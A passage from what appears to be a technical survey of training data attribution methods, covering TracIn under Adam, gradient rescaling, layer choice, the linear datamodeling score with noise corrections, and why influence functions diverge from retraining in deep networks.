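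If the toy run used Adam, the size of the gradient would cancel out of the first step, so a first update on A, with a gradient of −1, would move w as far as one on C, with a gradient of −4. But under the plain TracIn formula, C would get four times as much credit as A. Garima and colleagues recognised that the derivation should change with the optimiser, but they expected the checkpoint formula to stay the same.

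*In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the plain gradient step in the score with Adam's step. It treats the running averages from earlier steps as fixed, so the score includes an example's immediate effect but not its effect on later steps through those averages. Within a single Adam run, the loss changes from explicit one-step updates had a correlation of 0.999 with the Adam formula and 0.84 with the plain one. The paper reports correlations as low as 0.11 for the plain formula in other comparisons. The Adam formula therefore describes individual Adam steps very accurately, but this comparison does not test how well it predicts the effects of retraining.

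Ding and colleagues also estimated Shapley values by retraining on random subsets, once with gradient descent and once with Adam. The two sets of values had a correlation of only 0.06. Some of the disagreement may be noise, since Wang and colleagues warn that values from retraining can vary considerably between runs on the same data.

The practical benefit of the correction is less clear. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to judge the sentiment of film reviews, removed the lowest-scoring 30% of the training examples, and trained it again with a version of Adam. Accuracy was 86.8%, against 86.0% after removing a random 30%, a difference of seven of the 872 test examples. They tested the plain scores only on models trained with gradient descent, so the experiment doesn't show whether using those scores to choose examples for removal would have worked less well with Adam.

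The paraphrase tests also gave conflicting results. Wang and colleagues used the plain formula as a stand-in for Adam, and it ranked the source of a light paraphrase first among 320,000 texts. Ding and colleagues used a smaller model and about 1,000 texts, and the source ranked 150th on average with the plain formula and 7th with the Adam formula. The optimiser alone probably doesn't explain such a wide gap between the two studies.

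### Large gradients

Even when the formula matches the optimiser, a few examples with unusually large gradients can dominate the scores for many different queries. Garima and colleagues left misclassified training examples out of their lists of proponents and opponents for text and ImageNet because the same ones kept appearing as strong influences on unrelated queries.

A common fix is to divide each gradient by its length, so the dot product becomes a cosine and measures only how closely the gradients point the same way. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) applies this to TracInCP at every checkpoint. In a test that mixed MNIST digits with CIFAR-10 photographs, rescaling improved detection of the MNIST images by up to 25 times on a standard measure of ranking quality.

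In *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, Isonuma and Titov (2024) compared scores of this kind with retraining. They fine-tuned T5, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on four small datasets, then trained it again with each dataset left out in turn. The test questions asked for the number after a given number, in digits. Two of the datasets taught finding the next number, and two taught an unrelated task, counting the letters in a word. In each pair, one dataset had answers in digits and the other had answers in words. The table gives each dataset's influence on the test questions, rescaled so that the methods are comparable.

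| Training set | Retraining | TracIn | Dot product, final checkpoint | Cosine, final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same task, digits | 1.26 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Same task, words | 0.69 | 1.58 | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| Other task, digits | −1.06 | −1.08 | −1.68 | −1.64 |
| Other task, words | −0.89 | −0.58 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

TracIn and the dot product both ranked the wrong dataset first. Dividing the dot product by the gradient lengths, which gives the cosine, corrected this, and a second group of four datasets gave the same result. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from eight datasets. The cosine also overrated the least related dataset in the table.

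Under plain gradient descent, rescaled scores no longer add up to the fall in the query's loss, because an example with a large gradient moves the parameters further. Rescaling is easier to justify under Adam. Isonuma and Titov note that Adam also rescales the gradient before taking a step, which makes the cosine closer to what an Adam update does.

### Which layers to include

TracIn can use any subset of the parameters, and for large networks people often choose the last layer to save computation. Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, argue that the last layer is a bad choice for text classifiers. Nearly all examples use that layer in similar ways, so they produce large updates to its parameters in opposite directions. These updates mostly cancel, so the parameters hardly change, but each example still gets a large score.

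To measure this, Yeh and colleagues add up the lengths of all the examples' pushes on a group of parameters and divide by the distance that the parameters actually moved. They first compared weights with biases, the constants a network adds to its intermediate results. In a small news classifier with 21,222 parameters besides its word embeddings, the ratio was 16,789 for the 102 biases and 2,555 for the weights. The biases contributed more total gradient than all the weights together. Yeh and colleagues then deleted the top proponents of test articles and retrained. The output for the correct class fell by an average of 0.036 when the score included biases and 0.065 when it excluded them.

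The early layers did better in the same test. Deleting proponents chosen with the first layer lowered the correct output by 0.077, compared with 0.016 for the last layer. Deleting opponents should raise the correct output, and it did by 0.045 with the first layer, but with the last layer the output fell by 0.032.

Yeh and colleagues therefore recommend computing TracIn on the word embeddings, the first-layer parameters that represent each word. On three language tasks, this did 4 to 10 times better in deletion tests than existing methods that used the last layer. They caution that their analysis of the last layer covers models trained as a whole to classify text, and may not apply to models that generate text. The analysis still makes the original CIFAR-10 comparison harder to interpret, because that comparison used only the last layer for both TracIn and influence functions.

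### Influence that changes sign during training

An example's contributions can also cancel over time. In the toy run, TracIn credits A with raising f(1) by a total of 0.119 over the first two passes. From the third pass on, A's updates lower f(1) by nearly as much, so after five passes at the same learning rate, A's total is 0.008. That total makes A look as if it had almost no effect.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) show in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that such reversals can follow the stages in which a network learns. They trained a two-layer linear network to predict the features of animals and plants. The network learned broad categories first, then finer ones. While it was learning to tell animals from plants, the dog example lowered the loss on the sparrow, since both are animals. Later, when the network was learning to tell mammals from birds, the dog example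 raised the loss on the sparrow.

Lee and colleagues measured this by sampling parameters near each checkpoint and checking whether the losses on two examples rose and fell together. They then retrained the network without the dog, compared the losses throughout training, and found a similar pattern. Briefly removing an example had the largest effect when its measured influence was at its peak.

They found similar changes in Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. Very early in training, learning from opening brackets improved predictions of closing brackets and vice versa, but soon each made predictions of the other worse. The influence between tokens that repeat an earlier pattern in the text grew until about 30,000 steps and then declined. In a separate experiment, giving repeated patterns more weight sped up learning more when it was done just as the model began to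 learn them than when it was done earlier. Wang and colleagues saw a related change in GPT-2. Training on general web pages improved predictions on a mathematical text in the first few steps, then briefly made them worse, and finally had almost no effect.

Lee and colleagues warn that a sum over training can hide these stages, though they accept that it may still describe the overall effect correctly. A TracInCP user can look at the terms from each checkpoint before adding them up. When Garima and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, they found more of the mislabelled deer and frogs at checkpoint 30 and more of the mislabelled trucks at checkpoint 150.

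## How are attribution scores tested against retraining?

The most direct test of an attribution score is to change the training data, retrain the model, and compare the new output with the prediction. To test scores for single examples, a researcher picks a query and a set of training examples, retrains without each example in turn, and computes the correlation between the scores and the actual effects of removal, called the leave-one-out correlation. Koh and Liang tested influence functions this way on MNIST.

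Researchers usually measure the agreement between attribution scores and retraining results with one of three coefficients, all of which run from −1 to 1. Pearson correlation measures how close the points come to a straight line. Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so only the order of the values matters. Kendall correlation is the share of example pairs that have the same order in both lists, minus the share that have opposite orders.

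### Choosing what to compare with

The table compares the influence estimates and single-pass TracIn credits for the toy data with the changes in output after refitting. We treat each TracIn credit as a prediction that removing the example lowers the output by that amount. The last row instead compares TracIn with the result of repeating the single pass without the example. Skipping A, B or C lowers the output of that pass by 0.054, 0.324 or 0.354, respectively.

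| Scores | Compared with | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | Refitting | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| TracIn | Refitting | −0.13 | −0.5 | −0.33 |
| TracIn | Repeating the single pass | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

The TracIn scores are the same in both rows, but the correlation changes sign. Three examples are too few to judge a method, but the same thing happens with real data. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) distinguish between estimating a quantity badly and estimating a different quantity. They trained a logistic regression, which is simple enough for the effects to be calculated accurately, on small pictures of clothing. The ranking of examples by the effect of removal still differed from the ranking by the effect of extra weight. The effects of a single gradient step were almost uncorrelated with those calculated with the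 inverse Hessian. A low correlation is therefore evidence against a method only if the retraining test uses the same output, change to the data and training procedure that the method assumes.

### Single examples and training noise

If two training runs on the same data differ by more than the effect of one example, a single retraining mostly measures noise.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured how leaving out a single training image affects small image classifiers. They used 150 training and 900 test images of three MNIST digits, and 500 of each from CIFAR-10, so that they could test every pair of a training image and a test image. They trained a two-layer convolutional network on all the data from ten random starting points, repeated this leaving out one training image at a time, and used the last five checkpoints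 of every run. For each pair, they tested whether the average leave-one-out effect differed from zero. The test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing an average at least that far from zero if the image had no effect. Researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05.

The mean p-value was 0.331 for the digits and 0.692 for CIFAR-10. If no image had any effect, p-values from a well-calibrated test would average about 0.5, so the typical CIFAR-10 effect was indistinguishable from noise. When every run began with the same parameters and only the makeup of the minibatches varied, the means fell to 0.025 and 0.487, so most of the noise on the digits came from the starting parameters. Larger networks were noisier even with the same starting parameters in every run. On the digits, the mean p-value rose to 0.370 with a third layer and to 0.786 for a vision transformer, a more complex image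 network.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared the average leave-one-out effects on the digits with average scores from influence functions, gradient dot products and gradient cosines. No method's average scores correlated with the average effects. The scores agreed better with the effect of taking one extra training step on the example, which is a much smaller change than retraining. Some pairs of training and test examples had consistent effects across runs, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend relying on attribution only for those. They also note that earlier tests used few queries, with Koh and Liang reporting results for one and another team for ten.

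Retraining more times can reveal the effect of removing a single example. *LoRIF* reports a GPT-2 experiment that averaged each leave-one-out effect over 50 seeds and found a Spearman correlation of about 0.4 between these effects and the scores. The 50 removed examples were chosen at random before any scores were computed, so the test, unlike Koh and Liang's, also covers examples that a method ranks low.

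For a single retraining, Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error of a prediction into two parts:

expected squared error = (prediction − average output)² + variance of the output between runs.

A better attribution method can reduce only the first part. Fixing all the randomness, as they do, makes the second part zero, but the test then applies to only one particular model. The alternative is to remove many examples at once, so that the effect is larger than the noise. *RL-IF* (2026) does this in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error. Single records had almost no measurable effect, so the experiments also used random groups of 4,096 records.

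### The linear datamodeling score

Suppose each of n training examples shifts the output up or down by about a, and that these effects add. Removing one example then changes the output by about a, but training on different random halves of the data makes the output vary with a standard deviation of about a√n/2. For the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, that is about 112 times the effect of a single image, while the training noise is likely to be about the same size in both cases.

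The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) introduced in *TRAK*, uses such subsets. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Draw M random subsets of the training data, S₁ to S_M, all of the same size. Half of the data is a common choice.
2. Train the model on each subset R times with different random seeds, and average the query's output over the R runs. Call the average F(S).
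3. For each subset, add up the scores of the examples in it. Call the sum G(S).
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the two lists, and average it over many queries.

For one query,

LDS = Spearman([G(S₁), …, G(S_M)], [F(S₁), …, F(S_M)]).

If a positive score means that an example lowers the query's loss, F must be the negative of the loss so that both lists increase together. With only three training examples, the two-example subsets are the leave-one-out training sets, so the Spearman correlation of 1 for influence functions in the table above is also their LDS.

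Park and colleagues found that 100 to 500 retrained models are enough for a stable estimate. Retraining one model on a subset tests the scores of all the examples in that subset, for every query at once, whereas a leave-one-out run tests one example. They also considered judging the scores by looking at the top-ranked examples, but regard this as subjective. Two photographs can look alike without one having much influence on the model's output for the other.

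The LDS can also detect what two identical training images contribute together, because a random half of the data contains neither image about a quarter of the time. Leave-one-out effects can miss this contribution because one copy always remains. A method that credits both copies can therefore do well on the LDS and badly on leave-one-out correlation.

Adding up the scores assumes that the examples' effects add, which is only approximately true. One way to find scores that work well under this assumption is to fit them directly to the results of retraining on many subsets. Park and colleagues did this for comparison, with up to 300,000 retrained CIFAR-10 models. Few people have enough compute for that, but the fitted scores show how well additive scores can do.

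### Correcting the LDS for noise

Averaging over R runs reduces the training noise but doesn't remove it. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) calculates how much the remaining noise lowers the LDS and corrects for it.

Let F(S) now be the average output over infinitely many runs on subset S, and let σ_F² be its variance between subsets. Individual runs on the same subset scatter around F(S) with variance σ_ε². The noise-to-signal ratio is λ = σ_ε²/σ_F². (This λ has nothing to do with the damping constant.)

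The noise is unrelated to the attribution scores, so it doesn't change the covariance between the predicted and measured outputs. It does raise the variance of the measured outputs from σ_F² to σ_F² + σ_ε²/R. Pearson correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, and so

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R).

Using more subsets doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the lowered value.

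Vary and colleagues measured λ using 28,000 retrained models. They trained ResNet-9, a small image classifier, from scratch on 300 random halves of CIFAR-10, 40 times on each half. They also fine-tuned BERT on QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, and GPT-2 on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each of these language models, they used 400 subsets and 20 runs per subset. The table gives the median λ over the queries and the correlation that a perfect predictor would get at that λ.

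| Model and data | Median λ | 1 run per subset | 2 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| BERT, QNLI | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

On CIFAR-10, even a method that predicted every average output perfectly would score only about 0.77 with five retrainings per subset and 0.48 with one. The language models' outputs probably vary less between runs because every run starts from the same pretrained parameters.

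This makes scores from different data sets hard to compare. With five runs per subset, a measured correlation of 0.4 corresponds to a true correlation of about 0.52 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.41 on QNLI. Comparing two methods on the same retrained models is safer, because the noise reduces both correlations by the same factor for any one query.

The correction requires at least two runs per subset. Runs on the same subset differ only because of noise, so the variance between them estimates σ_ε². Subtracting σ_ε²/R from the variance of the averaged outputs gives an estimate of σ_F², which replaces the inflated variance in the correlation. If σ_F² is 1 and σ_ε² is 3.43, then with two runs per subset (R = 2) the averaged outputs have a variance of 2.715, and a perfect predictor has a correlation of only 0.61. Subtracting 1.715 returns the variance to 1 and raises the correlation to 1.

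Without the correction, someone with a fixed number of retrainings has to choose between more runs per subset, which reduces the noise, and more subsets, which makes the correlation more precise. Vary and colleagues prove that, with the best split, the bound on the error shrinks with the cube root of the number of retrainings, so halving it takes eight times as many. With the correction, the bound shrinks with the square root, so halving it takes four times as many. On CIFAR-10, the corrected estimate from two runs per subset had much less bias than plain averaging over 20.

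Published LDS figures often use five runs per subset, so a researcher may want a comparable number that includes the same effect of noise. Vary and colleagues estimate λ and the true correlation from two runs, then set R = 5 in the formula. This was as accurate as doing five runs per subset and took two to five times fewer retrainings.

A second bias comes from using a limited number of subsets. If ρ is the true Spearman correlation and τ the true Kendall correlation, the average Spearman correlation over samples of M subsets is

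((M − 2)ρ + 3τ)/(M + 1).

Kendall correlations are usually closer to zero than Spearman correlations, so the estimate tends to be too low. For outputs that follow a joint normal distribution with ρ = 0.5, the average estimate is 0.41 with four subsets and 0.49 with 32. Averaging over thousands of queries removes much of the random error but leaves this bias. Vary and colleagues remove it with a formula that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1948:

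corrected Spearman = ((M + 1) × measured Spearman − 3 × measured Kendall)/(M − 2).

On CIFAR-10, 32 subsets with this correction gave the same accuracy as 96 without it. Four subsets gave a typical error of 3.2%, measured against the score from all 300. But four subsets still required 160 retrainings, because the experiment averaged the output for each subset over 40 runs.

The attribution scores are also noisy, because they depend on which trained model is used to compute the gradients. Averaging the scores over several models raises the LDS, and a similar formula predicts the size of the increase. Predictions based on two models, or five for an especially noisy method, were within 0.008 of the measured values.

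The noise correction applies to Pearson correlations, and converting the result to a Spearman correlation assumes that predicted and measured outputs are jointly normal. The conversion was off by less than 0.006 in 220 combinations of data set, method and number of runs, even though the WikiText-2 outputs clearly weren't normal. For very noisy queries, the estimated σ_F² can be near zero or negative, so Vary and colleagues set a minimum of a quarter of the observed variance. This leaves some of the bias in place when λ/R is above 3. Their largest model was GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, so the correction is untested on models near the size of current language models.

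### What a high LDS does not show

Even a noise-free LDS depends only on the order of the predictions, so it doesn't test their size. In the toy data, influence functions have a perfect LDS but wrongly predict that the label will stay "yes" without C. When Ilyas and Engstrom plotted predicted losses against true ones, they first had to rescale the predictions of two existing methods to match the spread of the true losses. Checking the size of a predicted change requires a measure of how far predictions are from results, such as the average squared difference between them.

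A high LDS is also weak evidence about subsets that someone chooses deliberately. Suppose 20 images together determine a prediction. A random half of the data leaves out all 20 about once in a million draws, so a test with a few hundred subsets almost certainly won't include that case. Ilyas and Engstrom remove a random 1% of the data instead of half, which keeps the model closer to the original but makes removing all 20 far less likely. Someone who plans to delete the top-ranked examples needs a test that deletes them and retrains.

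The LDS can also underrate accurate attribution scores. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four groups of training data, in which the model succeeds only if its data include group 1 or 2 and also group 3 or 4. By symmetry, all four groups have the same Shapley value, so adding the scores predicts the same result for every pair of groups, although four of the six pairs succeed and two fail. Rank correlation is undefined for a constant prediction, so the LDS is undefined even though each group's score is exactly right. In a retraining experiment with eight groups, a predictor that allowed for combinations of groups had a correlation of 0.738 with the results. Reducing the same predictor to one score per group lowered the correlation to 0.386.

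The LDS also averages over training runs, so it is a poor match for methods that describe a single run. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) raises this problem for TracIn. A low LDS means that TracIn scores poorly predict the average result of retraining on subsets, but they could still accurately describe the run that produced them.

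### Indirect tests

Leave-one-out correlation and the LDS are causal tests because they change the training data and measure the effect on the output. Indirect tests check whether the top-ranked examples have a property that influential examples should have, such as a wrong label or a statement of the fact in question. They take much less compute because they don't require retraining. *Bergson* (2026), a software library for data attribution, includes both kinds of test. It can compute the LDS from hundreds of retrained models. For models too large to retrain that often, it supplies a set of invented facts and measures how well the scores find the training texts that logically imply an answer. Its measures include recall at k, the share of the right texts that appear among the top k, and mean reciprocal rank, the average of one divided by the rank of the first right text.

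*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* uses this kind of fact tracing as its main test, on the grounds that people want to find the sources of facts. Its benchmark keeps the training procedure fixed and separately varies the number of facts, how often each fact is repeated and the number of misleading texts. This can show why a method fails to find a document, but it doesn't test whether the model would answer differently without that document, since the model may have learned the fact from another text.

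Relevance ratings also don't show whether a training example changed the output, because an example can be relevant without having had any effect. For models with 7 and 70 billion parameters, *LoRIF* used a language model to rate how closely the top-ranked training example matched each of 1,000 queries, on a scale from 1 to 5. A high rating means only that a reader would find the example relevant.

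Searching for mislabelled examples, as in the CIFAR-10 test of TracIn, is easy to set up because the experimenter knows which labels are wrong. But it usually doesn't test how training examples affect the model's outputs on other queries, and Park and colleagues warn that results may depend heavily on the details of the task.

Zhang and colleagues found that attribution scores can identify wrong labels even without a trained model. They flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 1,000 examples and computed scores from networks with random parameters. Influence functions, TracIn and TRAK all identified the flipped labels more often than chance. TRAK is the attribution method that Park and colleagues introduced together with the LDS. Identifying wrong labels is therefore not enough to show that a method's scores reflect anything the model learned.

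The untrained networks also gave LDS values above zero. Separately, Zhang and colleagues computed TRAK scores from GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning it on WikiText-2, and tested both sets against fine-tuned models. The LDS was 0.182 for scores from the original GPT-2 and 0.161 for scores from the fine-tuned one. A modest LDS may therefore mostly reflect similarities between the texts that a model can capture before it trains on them. This makes scores from an untrained or pretrained model a useful baseline for causal tests too.

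## Why do influence functions disagree with retraining in deep networks?

Influence functions estimate small shifts around one trained model. But retraining a deep network can end at very different parameters, because the loss has many minima and training often stops before reaching one. Most of the disagreement comes from this difference rather than from errors in the calculation.

### Agreement in larger networks

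Koh and Liang's correlation of 0.86 came from a network with 2,616 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, checked whether other networks give similar results. They began with the Iris data, measurements of 150 flowers from three species, because a network for this task is small enough that its Hessian can be computed exactly. They trained the network for 60,000 steps, then removed one training flower at a time, each time continuing from the finished parameters for 7,500 steps. They compared the predicted and actual changes for the test flower with the highest loss, using the most influential sixth of the training examples.

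For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the Spearman correlation between estimated and actual changes in loss was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. In another comparison, widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Agreement also fell considerably in networks with eight layers. Basu and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to curvature, because the steepest curvature of the loss grew with depth, and a local approximation is accurate over a smaller range when the loss is sharply curved.

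They then tested larger networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, retraining without each of the 40 most influential images in turn. The table gives Pearson correlations for the test image with the highest loss.

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.95 | 0.41 | | |
| LeNet | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
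| VGG13 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.32 |

The deeper networks generally did worse, but the effect of weight decay was less consistent than on Iris. On CIFAR-10, VGG13 and ResNet-18 had higher correlations without weight decay.

Each number in the table comes from a single test image, but Spearman correlations for the small convolutional network ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. Agreement was good for the 100 training images with the largest influence estimates but much worse for 100 training images around the 30th percentile. Koh and Liang had tested only training images with large estimates.

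On ImageNet, the correlations for two test images were below 0.15. Basu and colleagues doubted that retraining was a reliable standard here, so they also continued training for the same two extra passes without removing any images. The loss fell by 0.679 on one test image and rose by 0.066 on the other. Changes from extra training alone could hide the effect of removing one image out of 1.2 million.

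### How much of the fragility came from the test?

*Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano et al., 2023) repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no statistically significant effect of depth or width on the Spearman correlation, although the curvature still increased with size. The paper attributes the earlier trend to a lack of repetition and statistical testing.

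This reply weakens the Iris result but doesn't settle the matter. Epifano and colleagues retrained only the top layer after each removal. With the lower layers fixed, fitting the top layer is a convex problem much like logistic regression, so extra depth was less likely to cause errors. Agreement still fell sharply in larger networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and only a small fully connected network on MNIST had a significant correlation.

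They also object to measuring agreement by Spearman correlation, which was about 0.85 in two of their experiments even though the estimates followed the actual changes closely in only one. Their other objection is to continuing training from the finished parameters instead of retraining from scratch. On Iris, the test loss settled smoothly during the continued training, but on MNIST it jumped around, which suggests that the network had left its original minimum. Basu and colleagues had found that both kinds of retraining gave similar correlations, but later experiments found large differences between them.

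Epifano and colleagues conclude that the flawed tests provide no evidence that influence functions are inaccurate. That conclusion seems too generous, because those tests cannot show that influence functions are accurate either. To find out why influence estimates disagree with retraining, we need to separate the effect of removing a training example from the effects of everything else that changes during retraining.

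### Five sources of disagreement

Bae and colleagues divided the disagreement between influence functions and retraining into parts. They started with ordinary retraining and changed one feature at a time until they reached the influence function's calculation. Each change accounts for one part of the disagreement.

The warm-start gap is the difference between the results of retraining from the original random parameters (a cold start) and continuing from the trained ones (a warm start). If the loss had a single lowest point, both would end there. They can differ if the toy model has a second input u and a second parameter v, so that its output is wx + vu. Examples A, B and C have u = 0, and a new example D has x = 0, u = 1 and a target of 1. Training from zero with D included brings v to 1. If we then remove D and retrain from zero, v stays at 0, because no other example affects it. If we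 instead continue from the trained model, v stays at 1. The influence estimate agrees with the warm start that removing D changes nothing, because the trained model fits D exactly and D's gradient is therefore zero.

D has a leverage of 1, and the leverage correction fails at that value. A network with enough parameters to fit all its training data may have many training examples that partly resemble D.

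The proximity gap comes from damping. Adding λ to the diagonal of the curvature matrix has the same effect as adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖² to the loss, where θˢ are the trained parameters. The penalty keeps the new parameters closer to θˢ than continued training would.

The non-convergence gap arises when training stops early. Part of the change after removing data then comes from finishing the training, as it did when the toy model stopped at w = 1.4. The extra passes on ImageNet measured the same kind of change.

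The last two sources are errors in the estimate itself. Linearisation error comes from replacing curved functions with local approximations, and solver error comes from approximating the product with the inverse curvature matrix.

To measure the five parts for each of a range of models, Bae and colleagues removed 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time. They trained each version of the problem and measured the average distance between the resulting outputs on the training data. Cold-start runs started from the original run's initial parameters and followed its minibatch order until its final epoch. The distances below can be compared within a row but not between rows.

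| Model and data | Warm-start gap | Proximity gap | Non-convergence gap | Linearisation error | Solver error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer data | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Multilayer perceptron, FashionMNIST | 2.97 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.43 | 4.06 | 4.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Small transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.93 | 30.76 | 61.68 | 5.00 | 3.32 |

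In the neural networks, the three gaps were much larger than the two errors. The gaps can partly cancel, so their sum is only an upper limit on the total disagreement. Linearisation error was small partly because removing one example barely changes the training loss. In a perceptron trained on MNIST, it rose sharply when Bae and colleagues removed a larger share of the data.

In the same perceptron, weight decay reduced all five parts, which fits the Iris result. Longer training reduced the non-convergence gap, and a wider network had less linearisation error. Depth had no strong relationship with any of the five, contrary to what Basu and colleagues found. More damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but widened the proximity gap, so damping can make an estimate easier to compute while moving it further from the effect of retraining.

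### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae and colleagues used this breakdown to define a quantity that influence functions do estimate well. The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) gives the parameters θ that minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖².

Here ε is the amount of weight taken away from example z, so ε = 1/n corresponds to removal.

The first term penalises changes to the model's predictions on the training data. For a new output y and an old output yˢ, the Bregman divergence is

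Dᵢ(y, yˢ) = ℓᵢ(y) − ℓᵢ(yˢ) − ∇ℓᵢ(yˢ) · (y − yˢ),

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i as a function of the model's output. It measures how far the loss at the new output lies above the straight line that touches the loss curve at the old output. For squared error, this is half the squared difference between the two outputs. The effect is to replace each training target with the model's current prediction. When ε is zero, the trained model is already optimal, even if training stopped early, so nothing in this term rewards finishing the original training.

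The second term favors a higher loss on z, which mimics the effect of removing z. The third term is the penalty that corresponds to damping.

When the toy model's training stops at w = 1.4, the PBRF for removing A raises w by 0.08 without damping, and the influence estimate is 0.067. Refitting changes w by 0.2, but half of that change comes from finishing the training. With damping of λ = 1, the PBRF falls to 0.05 and the influence estimate to 0.044.

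Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates on MNIST with all three alternatives. The table gives Pearson correlations between the estimated and measured changes in test loss.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Warm-start retraining | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
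| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Each comparison uses only 20 deletions. With 20 pairs of unrelated, roughly normal values, correlations between about −0.44 and 0.44 are common, so the two retraining results for ResNet-20 are consistent with either no relationship or a moderate one. The −0.55 for the perceptron deserves little weight because an appendix table gives −0.10 for what appears to be the same comparison, and the Spearman correlation is 0.01 in both places. Randomly chosen examples also tend to have small effects, which training noise can easily hide.

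Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the PBRF results. Even the lowest correlation, 0.81, has an approximate 95% range of 0.57 to 0.92. The experiment is therefore good evidence that influence estimates track the PBRF, but weaker evidence that they are unrelated to retraining.

Another test supports the explanation that training was unfinished. Bae and colleagues continued training the perceptron twice, once on all the data and once without the chosen example, and took the difference between the results. Influence estimates correlated at 0.73 with this difference, compared with 0.21 for the change after a single continued run without the example. Subtracting the effect of longer training therefore removed much of the disagreement.

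### When is the PBRF the right answer?

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions in neural networks accurately estimate a different quantity from the one people usually assume. Their results support this description of what influence functions compute, but whether the estimate is useful depends on what someone plans to do with it.

The PBRF can be enough for finding suspicious data. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of the images in a subset of MNIST, then ranked all the images by how much each affected its own loss. The top 20% of the PBRF ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, and influence functions did about as well. A person checking labels doesn't need to know what a retrained model would predict, because they can confirm a mistake by looking at the image. Researchers can also test a faster solver against the PBRF without retraining from scratch.

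People need the retrained result when they want to know whether a model would have made a prediction without a certain document, or when they are deciding which data to delete before the next training run. For D in the toy model, the PBRF and the influence estimate both predict no change, but retraining from zero without D lowers the output at x = 0, u = 1 from 1 to 0. Similarly, a network might have learned different features if it had never trained on a certain example. The PBRF is poorly suited to measuring that effect because it penalises changes to the network's existing predictions.

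A high correlation with the PBRF shows that the influence calculation is accurate, but the three gaps between the PBRF and retraining remain. A claim about retraining therefore still needs a retraining test.

The PBRF more closely matches small changes to a finished model. Bae and colleagues note that a proximity penalty acts much like training for only a limited number of steps from the trained parameters. If so, influence estimates should be most accurate soon after the data changes and less accurate as training continues.

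### Predictions fade as training continues

*Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* proves that influence functions can describe a nearby solution even when the loss isn't convex. If the gradient is zero and the Hessian has an inverse, a small change in an example's weight produces another point nearby where the gradient is zero, and the usual formula gives the direction to it. But training isn't guaranteed to reach that point.

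The larger problem is that two training runs can drift apart after a small change. Let S be the sum of the learning rates over all the steps so far. The paper proves that, under smoothness assumptions, the distance between the parameters with and without the change is at most

C ε S (1 + e^(2AS)).

Here ε is the size of the change in weight, C limits how much that change alters the gradient, and A limits how quickly the loss and its gradient vary with the parameters. The bound grows exponentially with S, whereas influence functions rely on the distance staying roughly proportional to ε.

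The exponential arises because each update multiplies the existing difference. If the curvature in some direction is h, a step with learning rate η multiplies the difference in that direction by about 1 − ηh. Positive curvature usually shrinks the difference, which is why only 0.054 of A's original 0.1 remained at the end of the pass in the toy run. Negative curvature makes it grow. The most negative curvature in the paper's ResNet was about −5. With a learning rate of 0.01, a difference in that direction would grow by 5% per step, or about 130-fold in 100 steps if the curvature stayed the same.

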